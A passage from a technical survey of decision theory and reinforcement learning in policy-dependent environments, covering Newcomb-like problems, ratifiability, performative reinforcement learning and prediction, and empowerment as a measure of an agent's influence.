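The only difference from the original formula is the π in the environment's factor, which can now change when the agent switches policies.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but cannot foresee how the agent's random draw will come out, and fills the opaque box with probability p. For any fixed p, taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more than taking one. But the policy as a whole is worth p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000:

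| p | Taking one box | Taking both boxes | Whole policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The policy's value is highest at p = 1, where the agent never takes both boxes.

Importance sampling fails here because the environment's factors no longer cancel. The history in which the agent takes one box and finds the million has probability 0.25 when p is 0.5 and probability 1 when p is 1. The true ratio is 4, but the policy factors alone give 2. The method would estimate from records collected at p = 0.5 that always taking one box is worth $500,000 and always taking both is worth $501,000, but the true values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. The car company made the same mistake when it used a test of a mixed policy to predict the results of a careful one.

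### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study value-based agents, which estimate the future reward from each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest value available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

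Their main theorem concerns agents that become greedy over time, so that they almost always take the action that looks best, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles down. Any policy such an agent settles on must be ratifiable in every state it keeps visiting. If the policy kept taking a worse action, the agent would learn this from its accurate estimates and change its behaviour. Q-learning and other common methods satisfy the accuracy condition if the agent never stops exploring, its learning rates are suitable and the environment responds continuously to the policy. So if such an agent settles in Newcomb's problem, it settles at p = 0 and earns $1,000.

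However, the policy might not settle. Suppose an agent averages all its past rewards for each action and has nearly always taken one box. Its occasional experiments with both boxes pay $1,001,000, so it eventually switches to taking both. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and a single payment of $1,000 can lower the average for taking both below $1,000,000. The agent switches back, and needs about a thousand more successful experiments before taking both looks better again. Its policy never converges, but it takes one box nearly all the time. Bell and colleagues' theorems about long-run frequencies allow this behaviour.

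An agent that stops exploring can also keep taking one box, because it may never find out that taking both would pay more. For such an agent, the theorem guarantees only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good, which is trivially true if it always takes the same action.

A ratifiable policy need not be a good one, even compared with other ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent chooses between options a and b, and its opponent's choice is drawn from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable. Choosing a with probability 1/3 is also ratifiable, but its expected payoff is only 2/3.

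### Death in Damascus

In a problem published by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1976, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and will wait there. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows the man's policy but not the outcome of his random draw. If he stays with probability p, Death waits in Damascus with probability p. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, so staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing 10p.

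Fleeing is better if p is above 1/2, and staying is better if p is below 1/2. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to choose each city with probability 1/2. This policy is also optimal, since it is worth 5 and choosing either city with certainty is worth 0. An ordinary Markov decision process, where rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the action, has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

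Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. Suppose there is one state and two actions. Always taking one action is ratifiable if that action is then at least as good as the other. If this holds for neither action, the difference between their values changes sign as the probability of the first action goes from 0 to 1. The difference is continuous, so it is zero at some probability in between, and mixing the actions with that probability is ratifiable. If Death instead always went to the more likely city, and to Damascus in a tie, the difference would jump past zero and there would be no ratifiable policy.

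### Learners that never settle

An agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. An ε-greedy agent takes the action that looks best, except for a small chance ε of trying another. As ε shrinks, the agent almost always chooses one city in Death in Damascus, so it can never settle on the ratifiable policy, which is an even mix of the two cities.

A softmax agent can randomize, because it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is a temperature that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents on a version of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 simulations at each of many cooling speeds, the agents reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly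 enough.

They also constructed a problem with three actions and proved that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in it. The only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but near that mix, whichever action the agent takes slightly more often also gives slightly more reward, so any small imbalance grows.

A more natural example may be rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs each, softmax and ε-greedy agents failed to settle, and the ε-greedy agents switched between moves in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of agent converges here.

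### Environments that simulate the agent

An environment could find out an agent's policy by running a copy of the agent. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that can run such a copy on any history, including one that never happens. They call these extended environments.

In one of their examples, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. Its reward is 1 for pushing the button and −1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, its action doesn't affect the reward. The environment instead runs a copy of the agent to see whether it would have pushed a button if there had been one, and gives −1 if so and 1 if not. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages 0.5. But whenever there is a button, the reward for pushing it is 2 higher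 than for leaving it, so the only ratifiable policy is always to push.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds:

| Algorithm | Average reward per turn |
| --- | --- |
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

Q-learning and DQN learn action values. A2C and PPO adjust their policies more directly, so Bell and colleagues' theorem does not cover them, but they also did much worse than an agent that never pushed.

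In an extended environment, two agents can get different rewards even if they behave identically in every history they can reach. Suppose an agent always takes action a. The environment can compute what the agent would do if it had just taken action b, and base the agent's reward on the result. In an ordinary environment, the policy's choices after histories the agent can't reach don't affect what the agent observes.

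Alexander and colleagues propose modifying an agent so that it checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action forever. This never changes what the agent does in reality, but it makes the agent's simulated behavior in impossible histories much easier to predict. The change significantly improved DQN and PPO in two tests that combined a pole-balancing task with an environment of this kind. It would not help with the button, because replacing only the latest observation leaves a history that the agent could have produced.

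### Separating the policy from the action in a causal graph

The causal graphs used so far have a node for the agent's action but none for its policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds one. In a mechanised causal graph, each variable has a second node, which represents its mechanism, the rule that sets the variable's probabilities given its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

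In Newcomb's problem, the policy affects both the action and, through the predictor's mechanism, the prediction, and both of these affect the payoff. Intervening on the action cuts the policy's effect on the action and leaves the prediction unchanged, so taking both boxes is better. Intervening on the policy changes both the action and the prediction, so taking one box is better. Conditioning on the action also favours one box, because the action is evidence about the policy and therefore about the prediction.

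MacDermott and colleagues explain why a prediction should depend on the policy and not directly on the action. In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. If it takes one box only when the million is missing, a predictor who fills the box for one-boxers will always be wrong. Making the prediction depend directly on the action would also create a loop in the graph, because the action already depends on the prediction. The predictor can avoid both problems by asking what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is a fact about its policy.

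The graph also separates six ways of choosing:

| What the agent does in its calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on its action | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on its action | Both | Both | Defect |
| Intervenes on its action as a logical fact | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Conditions on its policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
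| Intervenes on its policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on its policy as a logical fact | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Unlike the methods that use the policy, those that use the action also take account of what the agent has observed. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary intervention on the policy changes only one copy, while a "logical" intervention changes both because it changes what their shared program computes. MacDermott and colleagues identify the last row with functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every instance of its decision procedure.

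An experiment can measure the effect of an ordinary intervention on a policy. The car company measured the effect of an action by assigning driving styles at random. To measure the effect of a policy, it would have to assign policies at random, for example by randomly choosing which towns get careful cars and which get aggressive ones, then giving drivers time to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows, even in principle, what experiment would measure the effect of a logical intervention. They suggest that conditioning on the policy is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to give different answers from a logical intervention only in problems that may not be well defined.

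### Choosing the whole policy in advance

An agent that commits at the start to the policy with the highest expected utility gets the best result in every problem above. It takes one box, chooses between Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, and never pushes the button.

In transparent Newcomb with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent that decides after looking takes both boxes whatever it sees and expects $11,000. An agent that has committed to taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't expects $990,010.

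In another example, a policy affects what the agent observes but not the fact it cares about. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only when there are no termites and the owner will pay, or when there are termites and the owner will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But the chance of termites is 1% under either policy. With a policy of paying, the letter arrives 99% of the time and the expected cost is $10,990. With a policy of refusing, the letter arrives 1% of the time and the expected cost is $10,000.

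A policy chosen in advance can require the agent to do something that no longer benefits it. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for refusing. Yet an agent that sees heads and pays loses $100. An agent that cannot bind itself needs a reason to pay at that point, and people who think rational choice should use all the available evidence deny that there is one.

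A learning agent also has to find the best policy. Bell and colleagues cite work in which the learner assigns values to whole policies instead of actions, and generally settles on the best policy it considers. This removes the failure in Newcomb's problem, but the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. A network could instead learn to predict a policy's value from a description of the policy, but Bell and colleagues consider the practicality of this an open question.

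### Acting as if one might be in the simulation

A causal agent can have a reason to take one box if it is unsure whether it is the real agent. A predictor might work by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent would not know it was in a simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this idea extends.

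Suppose the agent is 50% confident that it is in the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is not, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

The same approach works for a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. We can model this predictor as tossing a coin, then simulating the agent after tails and filling the box at random after heads. The agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails, so on average one in three of its choices takes place in a simulation. If it uses 1/3 as its probability of being simulated, taking one box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying by 1.5, the average number of choices, gives $499,000, which is the difference between the value of the one-box policy ($750,000) and that of the two-box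 policy ($251,000).

Cooper and colleagues generalise this to anything in the environment that depends on the agent's policy, whether or not it runs a simulation. If the dependence is differentiable, so that small changes in the policy have smooth effects, we can assign a probability to the agent being each part of the environment that depends on its policy. With these probabilities, the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a causal agent.

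But other policies can be ratifiable too, because the test looks only at small changes. In one example, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who must choose twice and remembers nothing of her first choice when she makes the second. The twin counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If the woman cooperates with probability p, the twin cooperates each time with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3, and the policy is worth 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). There are three ratifiable policies:

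| Chance of cooperating | Value of the policy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best possible and the middle one is the worst possible. A causal agent that accepts any ratifiable policy could therefore choose either, so it still has to compare whole policies to know which to adopt.

The method can also fail if the dependence is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem in which no reasonable assignment of probabilities makes the best policy ratifiable. It is also unclear whether the agent should believe it might be part of the predictor. That is plausible if the predictor runs the agent's code, but much less so if it read the agent's genes at birth. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does. Even if this is right, it would not help a value-based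 learner, because its estimates come from the rewards of its real choices.

### Planning against the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that this problem led to the theory. Each hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent evaluates each policy under the distribution in the set that is least favourable to that policy, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

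*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows how such a hypothesis can represent a perfect predictor. The set includes one possibility for each policy that the predictor might have expected. If the agent does something else, the result is a logical contradiction, which the theory treats as the best possible outcome:

| | One box predicted | Both boxes predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
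| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Contradiction |
| Agent takes both boxes | Contradiction | $1,000 |

The worst case is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected that this looks like evidential decision theory with zero probability on wrong predictions. The two theories agree here, but in the blackmail problem the infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay.

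The method fails in the version of transparent Newcomb where the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the million. Suppose the agent plans to do that. In the worst case, the predictor expected it to take both. The box is then empty, so the agent can't contradict the prediction. The most it can guarantee itself is $1,000, the same as if it planned to take both boxes. The method therefore gives it no reason to prefer the plan that would earn the million.

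Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent for problems with a single state. It stores each possibility as a probability distribution μ with a weight λ and an offset b, and gives a policy the value

V = min [λ · Eμ(u) + b]

where Eμ(u) is the expected utility under μ and the minimum runs over all the stored possibilities. After an observation, the agent drops the histories that it has ruled out but adds their expected utility to b. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

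The agent faced Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, it chose optimally, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to apply the worst-case rule to. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, and any agent that maximised expected utility over policies would have done the same.

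A separate experiment tested the worst-case rule itself, in an environment that did not respond to the policy. One arm of a bandit paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with one. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world:

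| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

These Bayesian agents always took the action that looked best. Using Thompson sampling instead reduced the badly mistaken Bayesian's median regret only slightly, to 595.2. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided that mistake but did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution made it choose the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

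## Does repeated retraining find the best policy when each policy changes the environment?

When a system performs worse because its environment has changed, people usually retrain it on recent data. But if the system itself caused the change, the retrained version will change the environment again. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study this process for agents whose policy affects both the rewards and the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another). Their examples include recommender systems and self-driving cars. Retraining may never settle on a policy, and if it does, that policy may not be the best one available.

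### Two roads

Suppose a navigation service sends a share p of drivers along road 1 and the rest along road 2. Road 1 gets congested, so a trip on it is worth 1 − p. A trip on road 2 is always worth 0.4. If the service evaluates share p using traffic data from a time when the share was q, it calculates an average value per trip of

V(p, q) = p(1 − q) + 0.4(1 − p)

Once it deploys p and traffic adjusts, the true average is V(p, p) = (1 − p)(p + 0.4).

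A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy in the environment it produces. Here, that means no other share p′ has a V(p′, p) higher than V(p, p). A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest V(p, p) of any policy when each is evaluated in the environment it produces.

| Share on road 1 | Value of road 1 | Value of road 2 | Average value | Share after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
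| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | any (all are equally good) |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The only stable share is 0.6, where the roads are equally good. The optimal share, 0.3, is unstable because road 1 then looks much better than road 2, so retraining would send everyone there. Plain retraining, which repeatedly deploys the best policy for the latest environment, alternates between 0 and 1 forever and averages 0.2.

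### Stable policies and ratifiable policies

The share of 0.6 is also the only ratifiable policy, because both roads are equally good given how traffic responds to it. More generally, a policy that is ratifiable in every state is optimal in the environment it produces, which is what performative stability means. Bell and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that if a value-based learner of the kind they study settles on any share, it settles on 0.6. Ratifiability is a notion of equilibrium, although Mandal and colleagues write that Bell and colleagues' setting has none.

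The two cases involve different kinds of influence. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can defend the ratifiable policy of taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. That defense doesn't work for 0.6, because the service's policy affects the traffic that forms after it is deployed. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend 0.3 to a service that knows how traffic responds. A service that retrains settles on a different value because it treats the current traffic as a fact about the roads, when its own policy partly causes that traffic.

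### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative reinforcement learning grew out of work on prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. They note that one can view the data that follow deployment as the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters, so this influence is causal too.

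In an example adapted from the literature, a bank has equal numbers of risky and safe borrowers. It predicts that risky borrowers will default with probability 0.5 + θ and safe ones with probability 0.5 − θ. The predictions affect interest rates, which in turn affect defaults, so the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. If the bank starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining, θ moves to 0.2, 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the bank correctly predicts that 75% of risky borrowers will default.

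But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3, where the bank predicts that 83% of risky borrowers will default and only 77% do. The exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. This lowers the error to 0.1833, from 0.1875 for the stable model, even though the stable model correctly predicts the default rates it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

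ε < c / β

where ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, c is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. A strongly curved loss keeps the best model from moving far when the data shift a little. Under similar conditions, every stable model is also close to every optimal one, within a distance proportional to ε.

Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. In the road example, V(p, q) is linear in p, so it has no curvature, and the best response jumps from one extreme to the other as q passes 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1, no matter how weakly the model affects the data.

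### Adding curvature

Mandal and colleagues supply the missing curvature with a penalty, called a regulariser. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, d(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent expects to take action a in state s. Each retraining then maximises

Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) − (λ/2) · Σ d(s, a)²

where r is the current reward function. The penalty favours spreading visits evenly, and a larger λ makes the best policy change more gradually as the environment changes.

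In the road example, d is the pair of shares, p and 1 − p. Retraining takes the share from p to 0.5 + (0.6 − p) / 2λ, or to the nearest end if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, a service that starts at 0 moves to 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, and converges to 0.533. With λ = 0.25, it still jumps between 0 and 1. It converges from any starting share only if λ is above 0.5. The average value at 0.533 is 0.436, which is better than at the stable share of 0.6, but only because the penalty pulls the share towards 0.5 and the best share, 0.3, happens to lie in the same direction.

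For the general case, Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment has limited sensitivity. If the occupancy measures of two policies differ by x, then the rewards may differ by at most εᵣx and the transition probabilities by at most εₚx. This guarantees that a stable policy exists. Regularised retraining converges to a stable solution of the regularised problem if

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

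where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. As the sensitivities approach zero, a suitable choice of λ brings the value of the resulting policy arbitrarily close to the optimum.

This condition is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. In the road example, it requires λ above 17, although 0.5 is enough. With λ = 17, the service would send almost exactly half the drivers each way. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ would have to be about two million. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of problems with very many states.

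Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a grid where several agents jointly steer one actor to a goal. The learner chooses a direction, and the other agents can override it if a majority intervene, but each one that intervenes takes a penalty of 0.05. Entering most cells carries a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, but for some it is 0.5. After each retraining, the other agents respond to the learner's new policy through a softmax rule, in which a higher β makes their response more abrupt. Over 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.9, retraining with λ = 1 failed to settle when β was 200. When β was 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle faster.

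In another experiment, the learner took single gradient steps instead of fully retraining, and it converged with small steps but diverged with large ones. When the learner had to estimate the environment from sampled trajectories, more trajectories brought it closer to the stable policy. These tests measured whether the learner settled, but did not compare its final policy with the performatively optimal one.

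### Mixing policies when the response is abrupt

Limited sensitivity rules out sudden jumps, which are common when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Suppose a student will graduate only with help, and gets help only if the forecast is 0.5 or less. Then no single forecast is stable. If the forecast is 0, the student gets help and graduates, so the retrained model predicts 1. The student then gets no help and does not graduate, and the next forecast is 0 again.

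Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest makes the forecasts approach 0.5, which is also optimal. Farina and Perdomo show that this follows from a general result about no-regret learners. Such a learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model for the data it received, whatever those data were. Picking at random from all the models the learner has used gives a mixture that becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, meaning that no single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture produces. The proof needs no limit on sensitivity. Each data point is drawn from the distribution that the current model produces, so the differences between actual and expected losses average out, by the martingale property.

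Mixtures do not help the navigation service, because the only stable mixture in the road example is to use a share of 0.6 every time. Any no-regret learner therefore ends up with an average value of 0.40. It has no regret only compared with other shares in the traffic it actually faced, without accounting for how those shares would have changed the traffic. Retraining on all past data is even worse. Without curvature it is not a no-regret method, so the service keeps jumping between the extremes, sends everyone along road 1 in 60% of rounds, and averages 0.16.

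*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) extends the analysis to many steps. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average across the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition that weights the benefit of a different choice in each state by how often the agent's present policies visit that state, rather than how often the alternative policy would.

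Mandal's algorithm for local stability raises the probability of actions with high estimated value, adjusting most in the states the agent visits most. After T rounds, the remaining gain from local changes is at most proportional to 1/√T, however abruptly the environment responds. One of Mandal's examples shows that global stability may be impossible, even for mixtures. In this example, an agent must survive a series of stages to reach a reward. In environment A, action 1 is always safe and action 2 is risky, and in environment B the reverse is true. The agent always gets the environment in which its policy gives it the lower chance of survival.

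With ten stages and an 80% chance of surviving each risky action, the agent can survive at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. It can get close to this by mixing two nearly even policies, one leading to A and the other to B. This mixture is almost exactly locally stable, because at any one stage both actions are about equally safe on average. But always taking action 1 would give the agent a 100% chance of survival in A and an 11% chance in B, for an average of 55%. If the agent switched to that policy, it would always get B. Whatever mixture the agent uses, either always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 would look at least 20 percentage points better.

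The difficulty arises when policies change the transitions rather than only the rewards. If only the rewards respond, an alternative policy's visit frequency for each state is the same in every environment, so its gains in different states add up. When transitions respond, the effects of successive choices multiply. Mandal proves that a mixture can become globally stable to within a gap of at most γεₚ / (1 − γ)³, with no limit on how the rewards change. The term εₚ limits how far any policy can move the transition probabilities from a fixed reference, though the probabilities can jump within that range.

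This guarantee is weak if the agent looks far ahead. With γ = 0.9 and εₚ = 0.01, it allows a gap as large as 9 when the highest possible value is 10. Mandal also proves that no algorithm can guarantee an expected gap below γεₚ / (8(1 − γ)), about 0.011 here, from a limited number of trajectories (about 8,300 with 20 actions).

These results assume that the environment responds to whichever policy the agent draws from the mixture. They would not cover the earlier test of the self-driving car, where other drivers responded to the mixture as a whole.

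Several learners can also change each other's environment, as competing navigation services do. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game. It shows that, in one class of these games, a stable combination of policies exists if the environment responds only to a limited degree to changes in policy, and that standard learning methods come close to that combination.

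### Searching for the best policy

To find the optimal policy, a learner has to compare policies, each in the environment it produces. At the stable share of 0.6, the navigation service could try 0.59 and 0.61. After traffic adjusts, these shares are worth 0.406 and 0.394, so the service should lower the share. Repeating this would bring the share to 0.3.

Chen and Huang (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In each round, the algorithm tries many small random changes to the policy, along with the opposite of each change, and evaluates each resulting policy in the environment that policy produces. It uses the differences in value to estimate which direction of change increases the value, then moves the policy a short distance in that direction while keeping the probability of every action above a minimum.

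The algorithm could still stop at a point where small changes bring no improvement but a very different policy would be better. Chen and Huang prove that there are no such points under four conditions:

- Rewards and transitions have limited sensitivity to the policy.
- Their rates of change also vary gradually.
- Every policy visits every state at least a certain fraction of the time.
- A regulariser that rewards randomness is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

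The algorithm then gets within any chosen error of the optimum of the regularised value, not of the reward alone. The number of rounds grows as the inverse square of the error, and the number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power. Halving the error therefore takes about sixteen times as many evaluations.

Chen and Huang tested their algorithm in a simulation with five states, four actions and γ = 0.95, where the reward for an action equalled the probability with which the policy chose it. Both their algorithm and plain retraining started from a policy that chose all four actions equally often. That policy is stable, because every action then gives a reward of 0.25 and the regulariser favours an even mix, so plain retraining never changed it. Its total discounted reward is 5, while always choosing the same action would give 20. Chen and Huang's algorithm moved away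 from the starting policy and reached higher values, both with and without the regulariser.

The theorem does not guarantee this success, because the regulariser in the simulation was much too weak to meet the fourth condition. That condition rules out points like the even mix, which is far from optimal even though small changes to it bring almost no improvement.

The simulation ran 401 rounds of 2,000 policy evaluations each, or about 800,000 in total. This took under two hours because the computer could calculate how the environment would respond to each policy. A navigation service without such a model would have to deploy every variation and wait for traffic to adjust. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a formula for how the value changes with the policy, including the environment's response, and uses it to improve softmax policies step by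 step toward the optimal policy.

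## How can influence on future observations be measured?

A navigation service that directs every driver in a city has more influence on traffic than one that directs a few taxis. Comparing influence across agents requires a common unit. Most researchers use the bit, from the information theory that Claude Shannon developed to study communication over noisy channels. They treat the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observations as the signal received.

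### Information in two directions

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose an agent can switch a light on or off, but 10% of the time the opposite happens. If the agent picks each action half the time, the light is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the action leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the light. The mutual information between the action and the light is therefore 0.531 bits.

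Mutual information is the same in both directions, which is a problem when an agent acts repeatedly. Its actions affect its observations, and its observations affect its later actions. In 1990 James Massey defined directed information to separate the two:

I(A → E) = Σ I(A₁…Aₜ ; Eₜ | E₁…Eₜ₋₁)

Here A stands for the actions, E for the observations, and the sum runs over the steps. Each term is the amount that the actions so far add to what earlier observations already reveal about the next one. The flow in the other direction is

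I(E → A) = Σ I(E₁…Eₜ₋₁ ; Aₜ | A₁…Aₜ₋₁)

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on a conservation law that Massey proved with Peter Massey in 2005. The two flows always add up to the mutual information between the whole sequences:

I(A; E) = I(A → E) + I(E → A)

In the earlier two-step example, policy A repeats its first action after observation 1 and switches after observation 0, while policy B flips a coin both times. The flows under each policy are

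| | Actions to observations | Observations to actions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 0.6 bits | 0.6 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Policy B | 0.8 bits | 0 bits | 0.8 bits |

Policy A produces more 1s than policy B, but less information flows from its actions to its observations, because its second action is easier to predict from the first observation and so can add less information. Directed information measures the extent to which differences between actions show up in the observations, not how well the agent gets what it wants.

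### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry to its later observations, whatever the agent actually does. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it for an agent that commits to a sequence of n actions and then looks at the result:

max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Eₙ)

The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. In the light example, choosing each action with probability 1/2 achieves this maximum, so one-step empowerment is 0.531 bits.

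If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different final observations the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, describe an agent in a maze that sees its own position and can stay still or move one square in any of four directions. In open space it can reach 5 squares in one step (2.32 bits) and 13 in two steps (3.70 bits). In a corner it can reach only 3 squares in one step (1.58 bits) and 6 in two steps (2.58 bits).

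Taking the maximum matters even in simple cases. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent chose evenly among them, its action would carry only 0.08 bits of information about the result. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the one action with a different result half the time.

Empowerment includes only influence that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the person's empowerment if the person never perceives the result. They proposed empowerment as a general-purpose goal for animals and robots, which often do well to keep their options open. Salge and colleagues add that an agent with this goal will not seek out a state its designers want if that state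 leaves it few options.

Philippe Capdepuy extended the definition in 2011 to agents that react to what they observe along the way. His version is the maximum of I(A → E) over all policies and counts every observation instead of just the last. If the agent operates the light ten times and each result depends only on the latest action, its empowerment is 5.31 bits by Capdepuy's definition and 0.531 bits by Klyubin's. Abel and colleagues state that Capdepuy's version reduces to Klyubin's for agents that commit to a sequence in advance. The example shows that this is true only if Klyubin's version also counts every observation, a variant that Klyubin and colleagues allow.

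### Plasticity

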